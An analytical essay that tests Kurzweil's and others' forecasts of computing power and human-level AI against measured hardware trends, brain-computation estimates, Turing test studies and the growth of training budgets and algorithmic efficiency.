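According to a 2023 defense of Kurzweil's chart, the acceleration has not ended, even though GPU computing per dollar had been doubling only every two or three years. The defense relies on Kurzweil's argument that each technology follows its own S-curve until another takes over. On this view, anyone in the past century who extended a plain exponential for ten years would have guessed too low. The defense also adds the RX 7600 to the chart as evidence that the trend continues. On the fitted curve, computing per dollar was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023 and would rise about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold on a plain exponential.

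The principle is sound, since short records do miss changes of technology, but the evidence is weaker. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2023, while $1,000 worth of RX 7600 cards delivered about 8 × 10¹³. The cards fell short by a factor of more than 100, or about 75 after adjusting for inflation. On a chart ten centimeters high that runs from 1900 to 2023, that gap is about a centimeter, which is easy to overlook among scattered points.

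The historical claim fails for the most recent decades. Annual doubling, as in the late 1990s, would have produced a thousandfold gain from 2006 to 2016, but at Epoch's rate GPUs gained about seventeenfold. The slowdown also appears across changes in technology. Between 2000 and 2025, computing moved from fast single processors to parallel chips and then to numbers with fewer bits. Across these changes, from the formula's starting point to the average AI chip of 2025, speed per dollar doubled about every eighteen months. The formula's doubling time was already fourteen months in 2000.

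Newer data also count against the defense. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the fitted curve required a roughly eightfold gain, but Epoch measured a 2.5-fold gain. The defense's author also expected demand for AI to make chips cheaper through mass production, but so far it has made many of them more expensive.

Computing per dollar roughly doubled in the year of Blackwell, so the hardware can still match the old pace briefly. To return to Kurzweil's curve by 2030, however, computing per dollar would have to double about every four months, starting from the average AI chip at the end of 2025.

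## From brain-sized computers to human-level machines

Using a price trend to make a forecast about minds requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and the estimates differ enormously. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is more than a whole brain performs by Moravec's estimate, but less than a fifty-thousandth of what it performs by Kurzweil's highest estimate.

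### Counting a brain's calculations

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He called this conservatively high, and some of his own evidence suggested a lower figure. Lloyd Watts had written software that located and identified sounds in much the way human hearing does. Kurzweil noted that efficient simulations of this kind seemed to need only about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform. If the same held for the whole brain, the total would be 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second.

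In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He thought that copying a particular person's mind would require simulating every neuron and connection in detail, which would take about 10¹⁹.

Moravec started from the retina, whose function he thought he understood. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to perform a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This method avoids guessing what a single connection computes, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much processing per cubic centimeter as the retina.

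Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One resembles Kurzweil's multiplication but counts only the signals that cross a connection. Neurons fire about once a second or less on average, far below Kurzweil's 200. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections and 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

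The table below shows what each amount of computing cost at the end of 2025, counting only the chips, and when $1,000 would buy it. The last column assumes that AI chips keep doubling in speed per dollar every 1.7 years, the pace Epoch AI measured.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost at the end of 2025 | $1,000 buys it, by Kurzweil's formula | $1,000 buys it, at the measured pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
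| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $570 | 2017 | Already reached |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $5,700 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $57,000 | 2023 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | $57 million | 2032 | 2053 |
| Carlsmith, probably more than enough | 10²¹ | $5.7 billion | 2037 | 2064 |

Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. This is true only if hardware improves about as fast as he expected. A 1,000-fold error is ten doublings. On his formula, going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ takes less than nine years. It takes 17 years at one doubling every 1.7 years, and 25 at one every 2.5 years, the rate Epoch found for graphics chips up to 2021. At the pace of ordinary processors after 2015, it would take two centuries.

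The $1,000 price matters for working out when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, which was Moravec's question. A laboratory that wants to build one such machine can pay much more. By the end of 2025 it could buy the chips for 10¹⁶ operations per second for the price of a good car, and the largest technology companies could afford even 10²¹. Hardware has therefore reached the brain's level at a price that researchers and companies can pay, although the $1,000 brain is late by Kurzweil's own estimate.

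All these figures describe a brain that has already learned what it knows. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a machine that learned at a human pace would perform about 10²⁴ operations to learn what a thirty-year-old knows.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that the organization and content of the computation, which he called the software of intelligence, were critical as well as fast hardware. He found copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get this software.

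Researchers could begin by freezing a dead brain, cutting it into very thin slices and recording every neuron and connection. Kurzweil expected a better record to come from inside living brains. By around 2030, billions of "nanobots", robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the capillaries, scan the neurons up close and transmit the data wirelessly. Researchers would then work out what each region does and write a program that does the same, as Watts had done for part of the hearing system. They would run the program on circuits millions of times as fast as neurons.

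The timetable was tight, since a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 cannot depend on a scanner that arrives around 2030. In 2005 Kurzweil also relied on trends in ordinary brain research. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, he claimed that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and that working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objected that he never derived a date from this growth. If understanding of the brain started far enough behind, it could double every year and still arrive decades after the hardware.

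Brain mapping has advanced since then, mostly by the slicing method. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has some 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also does not show what the circuits compute. According to RIA Novosti (2026), Kurzweil still expects nanobots in the early 2030s, but he now says they will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud, after machines have reached human level without them.

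### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that software of human ability requires a scientific understanding of human cognition, which does not grow exponentially. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more exceptions they find and the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. They called this the "complexity brake". They added that existing AI programs were brittle, since a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game.

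Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that the brain's design must be simpler than his critics feared because it fits in the genome. Without its repetitions, he wrote, the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. A grown brain contains vastly more detail, so he argued that most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns, each of which researchers need to understand only once.

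This reply limits how long the design can be, but not how hard it is to understand. A short computer program can behave in ways that take years to explain. The genome also specifies how to grow a brain, which is different from specifying how an adult brain thinks. Kurzweil himself had written in 2001 that a brain's complexity increases more than ten-million-fold as it interacts with the world.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic than Allen in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post he wrote after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He saw no way to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, because researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that had to come first. If forced to guess, he would have said many more centuries or millennia. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance as evidence that human-level AI was far away. He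 said flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away. Yudkowsky didn't side with Kurzweil either, because he thought Moore's law was useless for predicting when a research breakthrough would happen.

### Learning from text instead

The approach that worked was to train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting the strengths of its connections to reduce its errors. This required neither a copy of the brain nor a theory of cognition. Robert Wright explains in *The God Test*, excerpted in Fortune (2026), that such a network starts without anything like a dictionary and develops its own way of representing what words mean. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that these systems work much better if people put no linguistic knowledge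 into them.

Allen was therefore right that brain science would not supply the software in time, but he was wrong to assume that the software depended on it. The complexity brake slows people who are trying to understand a system, whereas a training procedure can find a solution that nobody understands.

Kurzweil preferred the wrong route to human-level machines, but he had also sketched the right one in the 2001 essay. He expected neural networks to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. He gave this idea one paragraph and the brain several pages, but it describes well how developers built language models, which began to train on large parts of the web at the end of that decade.

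### Scoring the dated predictions

RIA Novosti repeats Kurzweil's claim that 86 percent of his forecasts come true. The figure matches his own review of 147 predictions for 2009, in which he rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct.

Outside raters were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. About 42 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. More than half of those ratings were "false", not counting "weakly false".

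For predictions made ten years ahead about a wide range of technologies, 42 percent is a respectable score. Many of the predictions were specific, and random guesses would seldom be right. But accuracy fell sharply when the horizon doubled, and the horizon for the Turing test predicted for 2029 is ten years longer still. A tally also gives a failed prediction about a gadget the same weight as one about the trend behind everything else.

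Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $7,700 in 2025, when it bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in average AI chips, or about one-fifteenth of the predicted speed.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to charity, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) doubted that a machine could learn enough by reading. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that what they get from books builds on that experience.

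Kurzweil (2002) published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each hold typed conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

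Even a computer that the judges could not tell apart from the people would rank in the top two of four only about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favor. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person has to settle such details.

Either man can call a session before 2029 if he finds the money. Nobody appears to have held one yet, so the bet remains open. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 percent, in the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

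In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed Turing's test. Kurzweil did not use the announcement to claim a win on a technicality. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he chatted with the program, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

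### Language models take the test

The claims became much stronger in 2025. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes work by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who used the version of the test in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Their judges were students and paid online participants, and each game lasted five minutes. When Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked it 36 percent of the time when it wasn't given that role, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

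Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning in 1950, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was part of a prediction, not a proposed pass mark. He predicted that around the year 2000, an average judge would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The result depends heavily on the length of the game and on the judges, and a 24-hour examination gives a machine far more chances to make a mistake.

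Segersven and Henttonen (2026) came closer to the bet's conditions in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to do worse because its training data contained less of that language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for playing a human. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide.

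There were so few games that the judges' true accuracy could also be about two in three. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a human, and were wrong more often than right when they did, because the model wrote it well. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Judges picked by a committee for a $20,000 bet would probably test for those weaknesses much more often.

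Some evidence also supports Kapor's point about experience. Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear convincingly.

Few researchers now treat passing a casual test as proof of intelligence. According to *RogueAI* (2026), the test assumed that fluent, fitting text is a rare sign of thought, which is no longer true. This makes the test a weaker measure, but when Kurzweil chose it in 1999, hardly anyone thought a machine could pass it without human-level intelligence. He deserves credit for the date even if passing the test means less than he supposed.

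### Vinge's window and the machines of 2026

Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 has four years left. In some fields it has already come true. According to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Also in September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

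Vinge, though, expected machines that surpass people generally, not only in mathematics and forecasting, and that take the future out of human hands. Kurzweil's current prediction for 2029 is also demanding. According to RIA Novosti, he expects that a computer will then be able to do any human job better and faster. The economy of 2026 does not look as if such machines have arrived. Todd, who is more bullish than most, found no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Companies may be slow to adopt what already exists, but a machine that could do any job better and faster would be unusually easy to sell.

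Todd mainly reviews how other people's forecasts fared over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts on two difficult tests were far too low. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054.

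Other reviews found smaller errors, some in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the median forecasts for 2025 as mostly good. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had risen more slowly than forecasters expected.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
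|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
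| Cybench, computer security tasks | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% | AI Futures Project |

Some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low, and the big surprises in mathematics came in 2026. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and the record covers only eighteen months. Still, no review found that informed forecasters had greatly overestimated AI as a whole, which was the usual complaint against people like Kurzweil.

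In the long run, the optimists of the 1990s have done better than their critics. Kurzweil told RIA Novosti that after he published his 2029 date, Stanford held a conference of about a thousand people who thought human-level machines would take a hundred years. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia looks even worse. But Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasons for it. In 2025 a dollar bought about 1/150 of the computing his formula required, and nobody had copied a human brain. Developers made up the difference by spending far more than $1,000 on each system and by finding methods he mentioned mostly in passing.

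## How spending and software made AI systems better

Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, but the developers of leading AI systems never kept to such a budget. The cost of the most expensive training run rose from under a million dollars in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A company with that much to spend can make up for a large shortfall in computing per dollar.

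Moravec had ruled out machines that cost millions because he assumed that each would imitate only one person. But a trained language model is a file of numbers, and its developer can run copies of it for millions of customers, who together pay for the training. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion. A company with that income can afford even a billion-dollar training run.

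### Three factors

Researchers often describe the resources behind a model by its "effective compute", the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the computing, effective compute doubles. The computing used is itself the money spent multiplied by what each dollar buys, so there are three factors:

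effective compute = computing per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the cost of training a leading language model grows 3.5-fold a year, and computing per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training computing grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measured directly for the years since 2020. Growth of 5.2-fold equals 2.4 doublings a year, and larger budgets account for 1.8 of them, or about three-quarters.

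The third factor, algorithmic progress, is much harder to measure. Older estimates are about threefold a year, and a newer guess is tenfold. The example below uses the lower figure.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run. A year later it spends $350 million, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, so the second run uses 5.2 times as much. If its methods are also three times as efficient, the second run is equivalent to using about sixteen times the first run's computing with the old methods.

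| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.6 | 7-fold |
| Dollars spent | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 530-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.6 | 240-fold |
| Effective compute | 16-fold | 4.0 | 940,000-fold |

If methods improve tenfold a year instead, effective compute grows 52-fold a year, or almost 400-million-fold in five years. Computing per dollar grows the slowest of the three factors in either case.

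Kurzweil's formula predicted that computing per dollar would rise 44-fold between 2020 and 2025. Hardware fell far short of that, but the total computing in a leading training run grew fivefold a year, or about 3,000-fold over the same period. The average AI chip of 2025 fell short of Kurzweil's formula by a factor of 150, a gap that budgets growing 3.5-fold a year make up in four years.

Other estimates of spending are lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted chips, energy and staff, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg follows only the record holder at each date and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about twofold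 a year. Even at that rate, larger budgets add more doublings than cheaper computing does.

Growth has also been uneven. In 2025 OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) The AI newsletter Transformer explains why in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Each earlier GPT had used about a hundred times as much computing as the one before. Another such step would have required 10²⁷ operations and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. OpenAI had meanwhile found that it could improve a model more cheaply with additional training after the first stage.

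### How long budgets can outgrow the economy

In Kurzweil's model, spending (N) matters because it makes each dollar buy more computing over time. In practice, developers used the extra money mainly to buy more chips and run them for longer. Kurzweil's derivation includes the total computing speed, N·V, but he plotted only V, the speed per dollar.

Training budgets cannot keep growing at anything like their recent pace. If a training run costs $500 million in 2026 and the price keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about a trillion dollars in 2032. Around 2036 it would cost more than the world now produces in a year, roughly $120 trillion.

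Several limits will take effect before then, including the supply of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, half as fast as the computing used in leading training runs. Developers can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top laboratories can keep doing so, but perhaps only for a few years. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as chip production. Speeding up production would require "dramatic economic changes", since capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

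Developers have also been running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which extending a run makes less economic sense than waiting to start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

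Money is not yet the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, whose payments help fund the expansion. But it also reports that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From then on, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending in the first quarter at $156 billion, up 11 percent from the quarter before. That is a rate of about 50 percent a year, which is very fast for sums of this size but far below 3.5-fold.

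If budgets eventually grow no faster than the economy, and chips keep improving at the present rate, the computing used for training will grow a little over 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to more than a year and a half. This slowdown would appear as a downward bend on a logarithmic plot. Budget calculations place it in the early 2030s at the latest, close to when others predicted an upward bend. Only faster progress in chips or software could offset it.

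### Lanier's objection

When Kurzweil was drawing his curves, it was far from obvious that software would help at all. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay for the website Edge, that faster hardware had not brought better software. He called this the "Great Shame of computer science" and thought he saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grew slower and more bloated as processors improved.

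His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop, and the job took all night. Lanier gave several reasons:

- Many tasks take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles.
- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck.
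- Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort on making the pieces fit together.
- Conventional software is brittle, meaning that a small error can stop the whole program.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, written later that year, Lanier added that computers could get bigger and faster without computer science improving exponentially. He did not rule out progress, but he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

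Lanier complained that software must be perfect in a world that works by statistics. The neural networks behind modern AI learn statistical patterns instead of following rules that programmers write, and an error in one of a network's billions of connections rarely stops it from working. Lanier had also granted that speech recognition and translation were getting better, and neural networks became good at both. His objection holds up well for the kind of software he described, but the progress came from neural networks.

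### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure how fast AI software improves by how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviews two ways to estimate this reduction.

The simpler way is to choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, and draw a line through them. Each line is usually based on only a few models, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and needed about a fifth of the computing. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be about 240-million-fold.

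The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 with data on hundreds of language models. They started from a formula for a model's average error L in predicting the next piece of text:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. The formula represents better methods by multiplying P and D by a factor that grows exponentially over time. The fit gave a threefold gain in efficiency a year. After a later update of the data, the 95 percent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

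This approach wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Developers with more computing may also have better methods, and the formula can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives sixfold a year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16- to 60-fold by fitting lines through the most efficient models. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous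 amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later models beat them easily, but that is weak evidence of progress among the best methods.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

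The tenfold figure is Ho's personal guess and the only one meant to cover all the training that follows pretraining. That stage has become important since late 2024, when developers began to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. On some tests, this improved results as much as any earlier change in network design, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers publish so little about the computing they use for this stage that nobody can estimate a trend.

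*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model with a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Training efficiency may not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of running models, but this finding makes a several-fold yearly improvement in training more believable.

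Ho found a tenfold gain each year hard to reconcile with what developers had changed. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the gain between them should be about a millionfold, yet their designs are broadly similar. He suspects that better data explains much of the difference. Developers now filter their training text carefully and add text written by other models. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3 percent of the computing to train. The 3 percent excludes the computing used to train the larger model, so distillation helps trailing developers catch up more than it helps leading ones advance.

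### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together cut it by a factor of only 7.9. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

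Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. In 2017 developers began to replace an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. A transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as computing increases, so its advantage grows. In the experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text, which also matters more in large runs, adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold over the eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year.

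For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total algorithmic gain over the period may have been only about 20-fold. At peak speed, $1,000 worth of average 2025 AI chips could complete such a run in about a minute. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold gain is a little over a third of a 3,360-fold gain, so nearly two-thirds of the algorithmic progress depended on having far more computing power.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all include one further improvement, which doubles their efficiency at any size. The series gains 63 percent in efficiency every year relative to an LSTM of the same size, but it is always twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly progress. Comparing new models only with a very old design can therefore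 show rapid algorithmic progress even after researchers have stopped inventing anything.

These results are less certain for large models than for small ones. The LSTMs in the experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is for runs about 100,000 times as large. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the total. The experiments also left out data quality and later stages of training, which may explain why the rate is so far below Ho's guess.

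Even so, the three factors are less independent than multiplying them suggests. Larger budgets bought more computing, which made the transformer far more valuable than it would have been on small machines. If budgets stop growing quickly, algorithmic progress will probably slow as well. OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since early 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, whose effects are hard to separate.

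### What more computing buys

In many fields, each doubling of computing power improves performance only a little, which makes exponential growth in computing less impressive. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records on how much computing power people used for particular tasks and how well the systems performed. In every case, performance improved by a roughly constant amount each time computing power increased tenfold.

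| Task | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |

Elo points measure the strength of players, and a player with a 242-point lead can expect to score about 80 percent against their opponent. The protein result is the weakest, because the researchers found computing figures for only five systems.

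Chess programs and weather models need exponentially more computing as they look further ahead or add finer detail. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program that looks four turns ahead has to examine 10,000 positions, and one that looks six turns ahead has to examine a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height makes eight times as many boxes. These figures support Lanier's warning that problems grow along with processors. He used the point to explain why programs got slower, but chess programs and weather forecasts kept getting better because computing grew exponentially for decades.

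The percentages probably give computing too much credit. Hardware and algorithms improved over the same years, so part of the apparent effect of computing may come from better programs. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. But weather forecasters regularly test what extra computing does before they pay for it, so the effect is real even if its size is uncertain.

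Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of general ability has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while the resources behind the models grew exponentially. If these gains depend on tenfold increases in computing, budgets determine how often they come. At the current rate of chip improvement, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after nearly six years. Developers whose computing grows fivefold a year reach the same increase in about seventeen months.

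### The quantity to plot

A forecaster in 2001 should have plotted the effective compute behind the best AI system at each point in time. IBM's team had already used a simpler version of this method successfully when it planned Deep Blue. The team estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points, and it calculated how much hardware it needed to beat Kasparov without considering the price of a home computer.

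The same approach gives a different date for brain-sized machines. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations, and dividing by a hundred for each earlier generation gives about 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020. Leading training runs therefore passed 10²⁴ operations between 2020 and 2023, even without allowing for better algorithms, while $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁵ operations per second until about 2030. The date for training runs also depends less on which estimate of the brain is used. Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation, 10¹⁹ operations per second, would raise the target to 10²⁸ operations. Training runs growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's level would reach that around 2027, while a $1,000 machine would not reach 10¹⁹ operations per second until 2053.

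In 2001 there was no trend in AI budgets to extend. Even in 2016 the most expensive training run cost less than a million dollars, and the later growth depended on investors who came to expect large profits. The efficiency of training methods was no easier to predict, since the transformer had not been invented. Of the three factors, only computing per dollar had a century of data to extrapolate from, and it contributed the least.

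## The argument that machines will improve themselves at a runaway pace

Training budgets will have to grow more slowly by the early 2030s, and after that AI can keep up its recent pace only if chips or software improve faster. People who expect a sharp upward turn around 2030 think machines will produce those faster improvements. They argue that once computers do the research, each improvement will make them better at it and so shorten the time to the next one.

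### Good's premises

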